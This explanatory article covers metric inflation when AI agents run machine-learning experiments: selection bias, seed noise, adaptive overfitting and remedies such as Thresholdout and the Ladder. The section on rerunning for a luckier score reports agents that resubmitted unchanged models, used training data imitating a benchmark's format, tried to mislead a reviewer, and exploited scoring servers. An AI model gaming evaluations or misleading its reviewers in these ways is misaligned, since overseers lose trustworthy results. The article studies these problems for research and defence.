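# Metric inflation and genuine learning progress in machine-learning experiments run by AI agents

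## How an agent runs experiments and what its score measures

In machine learning, metric inflation is a rise in a measured score that exceeds any real improvement in the model. Researchers have worried about it for as long as they have ranked methods on shared data sets, and the concern now extends to experiments run by AI agents. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to write and run code over many steps without a person directing each one. It changes the training code, trains a model, reads the score, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times over a couple of days. Some of the changes it keeps help models learn, but others raise the score by luck, by fitting the particular data used to compute it, or by changing how the code computes it.

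*autoresearch* (2026), by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is a small public example of the whole loop. It is built around three files. prepare.py downloads the data and contains the code that computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The agent can change anything in train.py, which contains the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop. program.md contains instructions in ordinary English, and only the human edits it. The agent makes a change, trains a model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and reads the score. It keeps the change as the new starting point if the score improved and reverts it otherwise, then tries another. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

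The five-minute limit makes all candidates comparable, whether the agent has enlarged the model or changed the number of examples per update. But, as Karpathy acknowledges, the loop finds the best model that one machine can train in five minutes, so people with different hardware cannot compare their results.

The score is validation bits per byte. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually came next had probability p, the model's cost for that token is −log₂(p) bits: one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8. To get the score, the code adds up these costs over text that the model did not train on and divides by the length of that text in bytes, B:

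bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token | preceding text)

Lower scores are better. If the model gives a four-byte token a probability of 1/8, that token takes three bits to encode, or 0.75 bits per byte, compared with eight for uncompressed text. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so the number of bits per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well.

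Karpathy's best-known run lasted about two days. Fortune (2026) reported 700 experiments, 20 changes that helped, and an 11% cut in training time when Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model. (Two days at twelve runs an hour would give only 576, so some runs probably ended early or ran side by side.) According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026), the agent searched on a 12-layer model, and the training time of the larger, 24-layer model fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The starting figure matches the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the code base from which autoresearch derives, where 2.02 hours was the record on 4 March 2026. RepoPilot's project summary shows a later version of that leaderboard, with two autoresearch entries and a record of 1.65 hours on 14 March. By comparison, switching to a different training data set had earlier cut the record by 27%, from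 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

The 11% is an improvement in leaderboard time, which is how long a machine with eight GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a composite of language tasks. The agent had instead been lowering bits per byte on a model half as deep. CORE can improve while bits per byte gets worse. When Karpathy enlarged the batch size in February, the record model's CORE score rose from 0.2578 to 0.2602, but its bits per byte got slightly worse, from 0.74504 to 0.74645. A faster leaderboard time is therefore better evidence of progress than the 20 wins inside the loop, because it uses a measure and a model size that the search did not. It is still a single comparison, and CORE can be noisy, according to the leaderboard rules hosted by Mintlify.

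Agents already do a good deal of research outside such demonstrations. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) as reporting that the company's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. As that share grows, people read fewer of the experiments and rely more on the scores.

### Why every score is an estimate

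Machine-learning practitioners divide labeled data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The agent sees scores on the validation set and uses them to choose between candidates. A candidate is one recipe (code, data, settings and training budget) or the model it produced. The final test set comes from the same source but is kept out of the search and used once, at the end, to score the chosen candidate. If the agent resumes the search because of the result, the test set has become a second validation set.

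People want to know the population error, which is none of the three. It is the model's average loss on unlimited fresh data from the same source, and a score estimates it with the average over n examples. If nobody used those examples to choose the model, the score is right on average and typically misses by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across examples. For a classifier that is right on 90% of all cases, the typical miss on a test of 1,000 examples is about 0.95 percentage points, so a score of 88.5% or 91.5% would not be unusual. With 10,000 examples, the typical miss falls to 0.3 points. Two candidates tested on the same examples face the same hard cases, so the difference between their scores usually varies less than either score does.

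Bits per byte is an average over many tokens, so its sampling error can be small, though neighboring tokens are similar, which makes the error larger than it would be with the same number of independent tokens. Karpathy advises people with small computers to shorten the evaluation text, which saves time but makes the score noisier.

Chance also affects training, which starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so a new seed gives a slightly different model with a slightly different population error. The spread of scores from one recipe under different seeds is the recipe's noise floor. More validation data cannot lower it, because the models themselves differ.

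Both calculations assume that the candidate wasn't chosen for its score, but an experiment loop selects the candidates that score best. The winner's validation score is therefore biased upward (or downward, for a loss), by an amount that depends on the noise and the number of candidates compared. A final test set is meant to avoid this bias. The validation-test gap, which is the difference between a candidate's validation score and its final test score, gives a first estimate of how much selection biased the validation score. Autoresearch as published has one metric on one set of validation text and no final test set, so the loop alone never produces an unbiased score for its final model.

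Much of the evidence about agents comes from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that keeps a test set back. It turns 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models, into tasks for agents. An agent gets the description and the data, and in the standard setting 24 hours and one GPU. It can check with a server whether its file of predictions has a valid format, but the server returns no score, so the agent has to set aside its own validation data. Kaggle often keeps its real test data secret, and in those cases Chan and colleagues made new test sets, usually from 10% of the public training data. *MLE-bench* compares the agent's result with human competitors' scores on Kaggle's Private leaderboard and awards bronze, silver or gold on Kaggle's thresholds; in a contest with more than a thousand teams, bronze means the top 10%. It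 doesn't use the Public leaderboard, which is visible during the contest, because submissions sometimes overfit it, as they can overfit validation data. The best agent in 2024 earned a medal in 16.9% of attempts, and *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven selected competitions. Medals are a coarse measure of progress, since a tiny gain near a threshold can earn one while a large gain elsewhere may earn nothing.

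### What would count as genuine progress

"The new version is better" can mean at least four things, each asking for more than the one before:

1. The new model has a lower population error than the old one, on the same source of data.
2. The recipe shows the same gain again when someone reruns it with new seeds.
3. The gain also appears on other data or in larger models.
4. The change that gets the credit is what caused the gain.

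A result can pass one of these and fail the next. Suppose an agent trains the same recipe 50 times and one seed produces unusually good weights. That model may have a lower population error, and anyone who only needs a model to use should take it. But the agent has learned nothing about how to train models, and the next run will probably be closer to average. A better recipe has a lower error averaged over seeds, which one run cannot establish. Autoresearch sets no margin by which a new result must beat the old one, but an OpenAI contest for very small language models does. According to Mintlify, a new record there has to improve on the old one by at least 0.005 nats (about 0.0072 bits per byte), and entrants must supply enough run logs to show the improvement at p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in a hundred times.

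A gain that holds up under new seeds can still depend on the setting in which it was found. In a run of autoresearch that an engineer described for O'Reilly, the agent tried 40 experiments, of which it kept nine and discarded 28, while three crashed. Validation loss fell by 5.9%. The biggest single gain came from halving the batch size, which let the model make more updates within the five-minute limit. That should help under any seed, but with five hours of training the same choice might be neutral or harmful. In the Hacker News thread on hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), one reader similarly worried that a change can speed up the first five minutes of training but worsen the best result the model could reach later. Another asked whether the improvements were useful ideas or "just industrialized overfitting on a particular (model, dataset, hardware) tuple". Karpathy's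 24-layer result partly answers that question, for model size. The rules of *nanochat* also require any change to work at every model depth.

Even when a gain is real, it can be credited to the wrong change. In the run for O'Reilly, a linter (a program that tidies code) on the rented machine kept resetting one learning rate in train.py from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent had saved the file. The agent checked the record of its own edits, which looked correct, but never checked the file that ran. For about four hours, experiments produced plausible numbers under a setting the agent had not chosen. Any difference between those runs and earlier ones mixed the effects of the agent's change and the linter's. The 11% gain from Karpathy's run has a milder version of this problem, because it was measured for all 20 changes together. Gu-log describes the changes as additive, but several could do nothing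 and the full set could still train the larger model faster. To find out which ones matter, someone has to remove them one at a time and measure again, a procedure called ablation.

### What goes into an observed gain

When a candidate scores better than its baseline, the difference can come from six places:

observed gain = true gain + luck kept by selection + fit to the validation sample + leaked information + scoring error + difference in budget or baseline

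The true gain is the difference in population error between the two recipes, averaged over seeds and under equal budgets. Luck kept by selection arises when a rule of keeping the best result retains training runs that scored well by chance. Fit to the validation sample is improvement on those examples that does not carry over to fresh ones from the same source. Leaked information, or leakage, is knowledge of the evaluation data that reaches the model by a route that will not exist in use, such as test examples in the training data. Scoring error comes from a bug in the evaluator, the code and data that turn a candidate into a score, or from an agent tampering with it. The last term covers a candidate that had more training time or tuning than the baseline, or a baseline that was weak to begin with.

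The equation holds by construction, as removing its terms one at a time shows. In an invented example, a candidate scores 85% against a baseline of 80%, a gain of 5 points. Giving the baseline the same tuning effort as the candidate reduces the gain to 3.5 points. Fixing a bug in the evaluator then reduces it to 3.0, and removing test examples from the training data and retraining both models reduces it to 2.2. The gain falls to 1.6 on a fresh sample and to an average of 1.0 over many new seeds for each recipe. The five reductions (1.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6) and the remaining 1.0 add up to the original 5 points. A term can also be negative, as when a bug hides part of a real improvement.

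The sizes of the terms depend on the order in which they are removed, because the terms interact. More training time gives a model more passes over leaked examples, so some of the inflation exists only when the extra time and the leak occur together. Someone who equalizes the budgets first will count that part as a budget difference, while someone who removes the leak first will count it as leakage. Similarly, evaluating on too few examples makes scores noisier, which increases the inflation from selecting lucky results. The total is the same in any order, but a statement like "leakage caused 0.8 points" is exact only for one order. The equation also doesn't show whether the true gain carries over to other settings or which change produced it, so those questions need separate experiments.

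Karpathy's design limits some of the terms. Every candidate trains for five minutes, the same as the version it has to beat. The agent is told not to edit the file that contains the evaluator, which removes one source of scoring error as long as the agent obeys. The design does not limit luck or fit to the validation sample, because the agent judges each change on one short run, accepts any improvement however small, and tests the seven-hundredth candidate on the same validation text as the first.

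## Choosing the best of many noisy runs

A loop that keeps every change with a better score also keeps some changes that do nothing, because their runs happened to score well. How much these changes inflate the result depends on how noisy each score is and how many candidates the agent compares, both of which anyone running the loop can measure.

### Where the noise comes from

Two runs of the same recipe can score differently just because they use different seeds. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) includes 26 runs of the five-minute autoresearch recipe on one Mac mini, with only the initial weights varied. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.038 bits per byte, five times the 0.0072 by which a new record has to beat the old one in OpenAI's contest for small models. The Mac mini's scores are probably noisier than a large GPU's, though, because it gets through much less training in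 five minutes. The effect of the seed can also be far larger. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the same training update gave a screen-operating agent anything from 0% to 86% success at locating its target, depending on which of five seeds it used. An earlier draft of the paper had treated a score of 0 out of 14, from one seed, as a limit of the method.

Fixing the seed does not make a run exactly repeatable. A GPU can add a long list of numbers in a different order each time, and because it rounds after each addition, the totals differ in their last digits. These small differences grow over thousands of updates. Hardware also affects results more directly under a time limit like Karpathy's five minutes, because a model on a busy or overheated machine gets fewer updates.

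The finite validation set adds another kind of error. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80%, tested on 5,000 examples, has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000), or about 0.57 percentage points. Retraining the model does not reveal this error, because every run is tested on the same 5,000 examples, which may be slightly too easy or too hard. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, found that training contributed roughly twice as much variance as the finite test set. The error bar that most papers print reflects only the finite test set, so it would have left out the larger source of variance.

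Evaluation can itself be random when a model samples its answers, acts in a simulated world, or has another model grade its output. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an unchanged agent completed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks in three identical trials. Twenty of the tasks switched between success and failure from one trial to another, but the switches happened to nearly cancel out in the totals. Scores varied much more in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where an agent writes programs that play simulated social dilemmas. Identical configurations earned the worst-off player 295 points on one set of five seeds and 100 on another.

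### How far the best score overstates

Suppose an agent compares K candidates that are all equally good. Each score is the true accuracy plus an error with standard deviation σ, so the candidate with the highest score is simply the one with the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the luckiest one averages

selection bias = σ × κ(K)

where κ(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and about 3.1 for seven hundred. With the standard error of 0.57 points from above, the best of 100 equally good classifiers looks about 1.4 points better than it is: it scores 81.4% and is really 80% accurate. Going from 100 candidates to 700 adds only 0.6 standard errors, whereas cutting the validation set to a quarter of its size doubles the bias. Noise in each score therefore matters more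 than the sheer length of the search.

The independence assumption usually makes the bias look too large. Candidates that face the same validation examples share much of their error. Split each error into a part c that all candidates share and a part of its own. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the separate part (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part raises or lowers every score together and has no influence on which candidate wins, so selection works only on the rest:

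selection bias = σ × √(1 − ρ) × κ(K)

With a correlation of 0.8 the square root is 0.447, and the 1.4 points shrink to about 0.63.

In practice, candidates differ in true quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality across candidates and e the standard deviation of the noise they do not share. On average, a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real and will remain on new data. If s and e are both 0.5 points, that fraction is half, but if s is only 0.2 points and e is still 0.5, it is 14%.

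Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this model experimentally. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as grade-school mathematics, four rewrites at a time, and scored each rewrite on both the small set of questions used for selection and 600 held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the model and task. The measured gains of competing rewrites had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.56, enough to shrink the bias by a quarter to a third. When a loop accepted a rewrite in its first round, the selection score overstated that rewrite's performance by an average of 9.1 points with 16 selection questions, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 with 256.

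Even a loop that tries one candidate at a time has this bias, because it keeps a candidate only if the score went up. A change that makes the model worse by exactly one standard error still beats the baseline about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain overstates the truth by 1.53 standard errors on average. Changes that did not help were common in Hu and Tang's experiments, where the first rewrite often helped a lot but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements.

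The same thing happened in a much larger agent project, *Build, Don't Play* (2026), in which research agents trained a program to play the video game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used to select it but lost 0.7 points on new seeds.

### How many improvements luck produces

Imagine that all 700 changes in Karpathy's run did nothing, so that the 701 scores, baseline included, were independent draws from the same distribution. The loop would still keep every new record. The first change beats the baseline with probability 1/2. The second sets a record if it is the best of three scores, which has probability 1/3, and change number k does so with probability 1/(k + 1). The expected number of records is

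1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 = H(701) − 1 ≈ 6.1

where H(n), the harmonic number, is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The shape of the noise makes no difference, as long as ties are impossible. About two of the six records fall within the first ten changes, two more within the next ninety, and the last two are spread over the remaining six hundred. A plot of the best score so far would drop quickly and then level off, much like a plot of real progress with diminishing returns.

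The formula allows a quick comparison of published runs. The table includes Karpathy's, the one described for O'Reilly, and three others. Two are from *MLE Agents* (2026), in which agents improved ranking models for a large recommendation system. The third is an overnight run for the coding agent gptme, which Bob (2026) described in *The First Overnight Autoresearch Run*.

| Run | Changes scored | Kept | Expected if no change did anything (± one standard deviation) |
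|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, two days | 700 | 20 | 6.1 ± 2.3 |
| O'Reilly | 37 | 9 | 3.2 ± 1.6 |
| *MLE Agents*, first model | 64 | 10 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| *MLE Agents*, second model | 43 | 5 | 3.4 ± 1.7 |
| Bob | 10 | 3 | 2.0 ± 1.2 |

Twenty records in 700 tries is far more than independent noise would produce around a fixed level, so at least some of Karpathy's changes almost certainly helped, though not necessarily fourteen. After a large real improvement, the score to beat is a single noisy draw at the new level. Later runs can easily beat it by luck, so lucky records build up again as they did at the start. Three large improvements, spaced evenly among 697 changes that do nothing, would yield about 22 kept changes, of which 19 would be luck. But many changes do harm and seldom set a record, which makes lucky records rarer than the formula predicts. We therefore can't tell from the number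 of kept changes how many are real improvements. The shorter training time of the 24-layer model is better evidence of real progress.

The size of the gain is more informative than the count, if someone has measured the noise. With the Mac mini's noise of 0.038 bits per byte, a hundred useless changes in one night would produce an apparent improvement of about 0.095. The figure could be somewhat lower, because one of the two pools of runs in *Who Moved the Frontier?* had fewer extreme values than a normal distribution. Late gains deserve the most suspicion. *Rehearse* (2026) analyzed logs of agent searches and found that the average gain from a change that worked fell from 3.6% in the early iterations to 0.3% later on, and nothing suggests that the noise also fell.

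Agents do not reliably notice when a gain is only noise. *research loops and self-improvement* (2026) describes an autoresearch-style loop in which the validation score was a fixed number plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, regardless of the model. The time window allowed at most 51 runs, enough for luck to produce an apparent gain of about 0.045 bits per byte. Some agents remarked that the scores seemed noisy, but none worked out that the score was meaningless, and all of them took each result at face value. When its other ideas stopped helping, gpt-5.5 began changing seeds.

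Bob found the false gains by checking whether each kept change could have affected the score. The score had risen from 0 to 0.333 in three equal steps. The first kept change specified where the agent should write its files, which plausibly fixed tasks it had been failing because the files were in the wrong place. The other two changes edited a file that the tests never opened. Bob attributed the last two increases to the first change, which was still in place, and to random variation in the evaluation.

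### Rerunning for a luckier score

An agent that knows its scores are noisy can raise its best score by resubmitting the same candidate without improving it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports agents doing this. The agents proposed 1,601 methods for training small models out of failures such as deception and sycophancy. A monitoring system built from language models searched the record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model," one agent reasoned. In ten cases the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who approved methods. Some cases fell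 into more than one category.

Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, and none became a method that the study reported as its best. This is about what the formulas predict, since the better of two scores for the same model is on average 0.56 standard deviations above its true level. That can move a strong method up a place or two but will not make a weak one competitive. But the 39 attempts are only those that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

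Selection is a bigger source of bias in the same study, and it involves no cheating. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best result for each failure is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. They compare it with the human researchers' best idea, which has much less of this bias because the researchers supplied at most seven ideas per failure and each was trained with three seeds. The agents' lead on the benchmarks they optimized therefore comes partly from having more tries, though the study also tested the winning methods on benchmarks the agents never saw.

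*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a more elaborate version. The agents in that study could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random seeds, kept the version with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Some of the gain may have been real, but every generation also selected for luck on the same test. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

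Using many seeds can be legitimate. The agents in that study invented a method that trains models with 16 seeds and averages their predictions, and anyone who repeats it will benefit from the averaging.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor can be estimated before crediting any change by running the unchanged baseline several times with new seeds and taking the standard deviation of the scores. A few runs give only a rough estimate. For roughly normal noise, an estimate from r runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2(r − 1)), which is 50% for three runs, 24% for ten and 14% for the 26 runs on the Mac mini.

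Accidental repeats are a poor substitute for deliberate ones. *SPRING-5* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rewrite the documentation of software tools, first estimated its noise from runs that happened to end with the original text unchanged. That analysis concluded that noise depended strongly on the model, with one model's scores varying less than half as much as another's. The paper now treats the estimator as biased and recommends deliberately repeating a fixed baseline. This requires no training and often no new runs, because the logs already contain the repeats.

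The repeats should also run under the same conditions as the candidates. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, the baseline ran again in the same job queue as every batch of candidates, so a slow machine or a software update would affect both. On 128 tasks with four attempts each, the baseline solved 103 of 512 in one session and 97 in another. The estimated standard deviation was 1.01 points for one version's score and 1.44 for the difference between two versions' scores. It was this low because the baseline got the same result in all eight attempts on most tasks, failing 83 and solving 10.

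The two figures from that study differ by a factor of √2 because a comparison includes the noise of both runs. It isn't always clear which of the two a reported noise floor refers to. *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition* (2026) counts a gain as reliable only if it exceeds 1.62 points, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs with different seeds, and appears in at least four of five splits of the data. The first condition alone is lenient, because a change with no effect would meet it about 16% of the time. *Outerloop* (2026), by Mengye Ren, found a similar error rate from 693 runs of unchanged code. According to *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a check on one seed there would credit about one in seven useless changes.

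A noise floor measured on the baseline may be too low for the candidate. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compared web agents that learn from a memory of earlier tasks with the same agents without that memory. The memory made results vary more from run to run in 17 of 24 cases, and by over 50% in 11 of those. Each case had only three runs, so the individual figures are rough, but the direction is fairly consistent. When a change could affect stability, the candidate should also be run several times.

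Some agents have started to account for seed noise themselves. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures seed noise first and reports every claimed gain as a multiple of it. The agent in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* had no such rule, but after one configuration scored both 295 and 100, it raised the number of evaluation seeds from 5 to 8 and then to 12. With 12 seeds, the scores were stable enough to guide its search.

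### How many runs a comparison needs

With n runs of the baseline and n of the candidate, each with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For this, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the two-sided 5% test and another 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time. Solving for n gives

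runs per arm ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

If seeds move a model's accuracy by 0.5 points, detecting a gain of 0.5 points takes 16 runs of each version, and detecting a gain of 0.25 points takes 64. With the Mac mini's noise of 0.038 bits per byte, confirming a gain of 0.0072 would take about 450 five-minute runs of each version, or three days of computing. Autoresearch runs each version once. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* measured a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the noisy regime. With that much noise, comparing single runs would get the direction of a real 7.7-point gain wrong 33% to 44% of the time.

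Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The experimenter gives the baseline and the candidate the same seeds and test examples, then averages the differences within each pair. If the paired scores have correlation r, the variance of a difference is 2σ²(1 − r) rather than 2σ², so a correlation of 0.75 cuts the number of runs to a quarter. Shared test examples nearly always produce some correlation, but shared training seeds may not. A change as simple as a wider layer uses more random numbers and changes all the later ones, which leaves the two runs with little in common.

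For paired data, the number of pairs needed is about 8 times the variance of a single difference, divided by δ², where δ is the gain to be detected. In the robot study, identical runs disagreed on any given task with probability 0.26, so one pass over 33 tasks could detect only gains of about 25 points or more, and three passes could detect gains of 14. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), where agents speed up numerical programs, a paired test on 40 programs can detect a 1.3-fold difference in speed with one language model but only a 2-fold difference with another, whose results vary more.

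*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a small gain that survived a proper test. An agent had edited its own code, and in a first test with eight seeds per task, the differences between tasks were almost entirely seed noise. The plan for the main test therefore called for 48 seeds per task that no earlier evaluation had used. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its episodes and the original 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2.

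Training a recipe again is enough to show that it is better, but showing that one agent does better research than another requires repeating the whole search, because the agent may find different ideas each time. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran the same agent four times on each of six scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering were similar across runs, but on one problem the gain depended on a particular reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs. In *Rehearse*, five runs of one ordinary agent loop on a forecasting task reduced the error by between 31% and 60%. The paper's improved loop did better on average and in four of the five pairs, but worse in the fifth.

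*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gave coding agents the same task many times. It found that a few attempts are enough to select a good result, provided someone first checks that it follows the rules, but that ranking agents and models against each other takes tens of runs.

### Rescoring the winner

Hundreds of runs for every idea would take too much compute for any loop, but only the few changes that matter need that many. To save compute, a loop can search with single runs, retrain the winner on new seeds alongside the baseline, and report only the new scores. Including the winner's original score in the average would bring back part of the bias. If a loop reruns the best of 100 equally good candidates four times and averages all five scores, the result is still too high by half a standard deviation (2.51/5). In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the system credits a best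 run only after its improvement on new seeds exceeds the seed noise by a set margin.

New seeds correct for lucky training runs, but not for a validation set that happens to suit the winner. Correcting for that requires new examples too. Hu and Tang tried a small version of this check by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used in the search. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search budget in a loop with 16 selection questions. The average bias of the reported gain disappeared, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain in their experiments, and they estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

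If the experimenter retests only one winner, the ordinary 5% test applies. If a hundred useless candidates each get a test, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99% when the tests are independent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tries, so each of 100 candidates has to pass at 0.05%. The 16 in the formula for runs per arm then becomes about 37, so each comparison needs only a little over twice as many runs. The number of tries includes every analysis as well as every model. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), when an agent searched through different ways of analyzing the same experimental data, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gave false positives in 9.6% to 12.5% of cases.

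Hu and Tang compared plain keep-if-better with several stricter rules for accepting each change, and none of the stricter rules produced better final instructions over whole runs. With 16 selection questions, a standard significance test at each step lost 7.4 points of real improvement with a smaller model on one task and 12.3 points with a larger one, because it rejected so many helpful changes. The robot study deliberately uses a lenient promotion rule, which passes a change with no effect about 28% of the time. But the rule only decides what the loop builds on, and all the gains the paper claims come from separate tasks, run three times each.

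## Using one validation set hundreds of times

The formulas for selection bias assume that the list of candidates was fixed before any were scored. In an experiment loop, the agent uses each score to decide what to try next. Over hundreds of rounds, the agent can fit the recipe to quirks of the validation set, so that the score improves on those examples but not on fresh ones. This is called adaptive overfitting. In theory, it can inflate a score far more than picking the best candidate from a fixed list does, but researchers have found little of it in benchmarks that people had reused for years.

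### Fixed lists and reactive searches

Suppose someone writes down k classifiers and only then scores them on n validation examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for this case:

P(any score misses the true accuracy by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The bound has two ingredients. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large miss for a single classifier to 2 × exp(−2ε²n). The union bound adds that the chance of at least one miss among k classifiers is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which brings in the factor k. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

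ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 5,000 examples, ε is 1.9 percentage points for one classifier, 3.3 points for 1,000 classifiers and 4.2 points for a million. The margin grows slowly because it depends on k only through its logarithm. The guarantee covers all the classifiers at once, so it still holds for the best-scoring one, even if that one is chosen after seeing the scores.

The fixed-list bound no longer holds when the agent reacts to the scores. The union bound has to cover every classifier the agent might have submitted, and with a fixed list those are the k classifiers on it. An agent that reacts may try one change after a score of 81.2% and a different one after 81.3%. A classifier can get 5,001 different scores on 5,000 examples, so the second candidate could be any of 5,001 classifiers and the third any of 25 million. Applied to all these possibilities, the same formula gives a margin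 of 9 points after ten candidates and 29 points after a hundred, which is too wide to be useful.

No real agent would respond differently to every possible score, so the tree exaggerates the problem. But even a very simple strategy can push a score well outside the fixed-list margin.

### Scoring 60% on coin flips

Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that no classifier can have a true accuracy other than 50%. Blum and Hardt describe how to get a high validation score anyway, without even looking at the data:

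1. Submit many sets of random guesses and note the score of each.
2. Keep the sets that scored above 50%.
3. For each example, take a majority vote among the kept sets, and submit the result.

With 5,000 validation examples, the scores of random guesses have a standard deviation of 0.71 points around 50%. If the agent submits 500 sets of guesses and keeps those that score above 50%, it keeps about 250, with an average score of 50.56%. A majority vote among them matches about 57% of the validation labels, because it combines their small advantages over chance. If the agent also reverses every guess in the discarded sets, their average score rises from 49.4% to 50.6%, and a vote among all 500 sets scores about 60%. On fresh examples the vote's accuracy is still 50%, because the scores carry no information about labels outside the validation set.

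For comparison, the best single set out of the 500 would score about 52.1%, and the fixed-list margin for 501 classifiers is 3.1 points. The vote's score is inflated by 10 points even though only the last submission depended on earlier scores. This inflation is roughly proportional to √(k/n), so it grows much faster with k than ordinary selection bias does, and 2,000 sets of guesses would bring the score to about 69%.

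Reporting scores less precisely does little to prevent this. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when scores on n examples are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.4 percentage points for 5,000 examples. At the time, Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is much more precise than that.

People can make the same mistake innocently. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation by Freedman in which an analyst picks the variables that look significant and then fits a regression to them on the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even though none exist. An agent that tries many small changes, keeps those that score slightly better and combines them does something similar, though most of its changes alter far fewer predictions than a fresh set of random guesses would.

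### Two ways to reveal less

The attack works because each score reveals a little about the validation labels. Two remedies from 2015 limit how much the agent can learn. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, where "holdout" means data kept out of training, such as a validation set. The agent can do anything it likes with the training set but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which handles each candidate as follows:

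1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, it tells the agent only that they are close. The agent can then take the training score as its estimate.
3. If they are far apart, the candidate has overfitted the training data, and the agent gets the holdout score with random noise added.

Thresholdout adds enough noise to its answers that no single holdout example has much influence on them. This property, called differential privacy, prevents the agent from learning enough about individual examples to fit them. The number of candidates Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of candidates that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

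That condition is awkward for neural networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. Even a good network may score much higher on the training set than on the holdout, so nearly every submission would count as overfitting. Replacing the training set with a second validation set in the comparison would avoid this but requires more labeled data.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives the agent even less. It keeps track of the lowest validation error so far:

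1. It computes the new candidate's validation error.
2. If the error is lower than the best so far by more than a set margin, it reports the new error, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and this becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the agent learns only that the candidate did not improve enough.

If the margin is one percentage point, the reported error can fall only about a hundred times, however many candidates the agent submits. Every other submission just repeats the previous answer. This leaves far fewer branches in the tree of possible candidates, so the union bound becomes useful again. With k submissions and n validation examples, the worst-case error of the reported score grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, compared with √(k/n) for an ordinary leaderboard.

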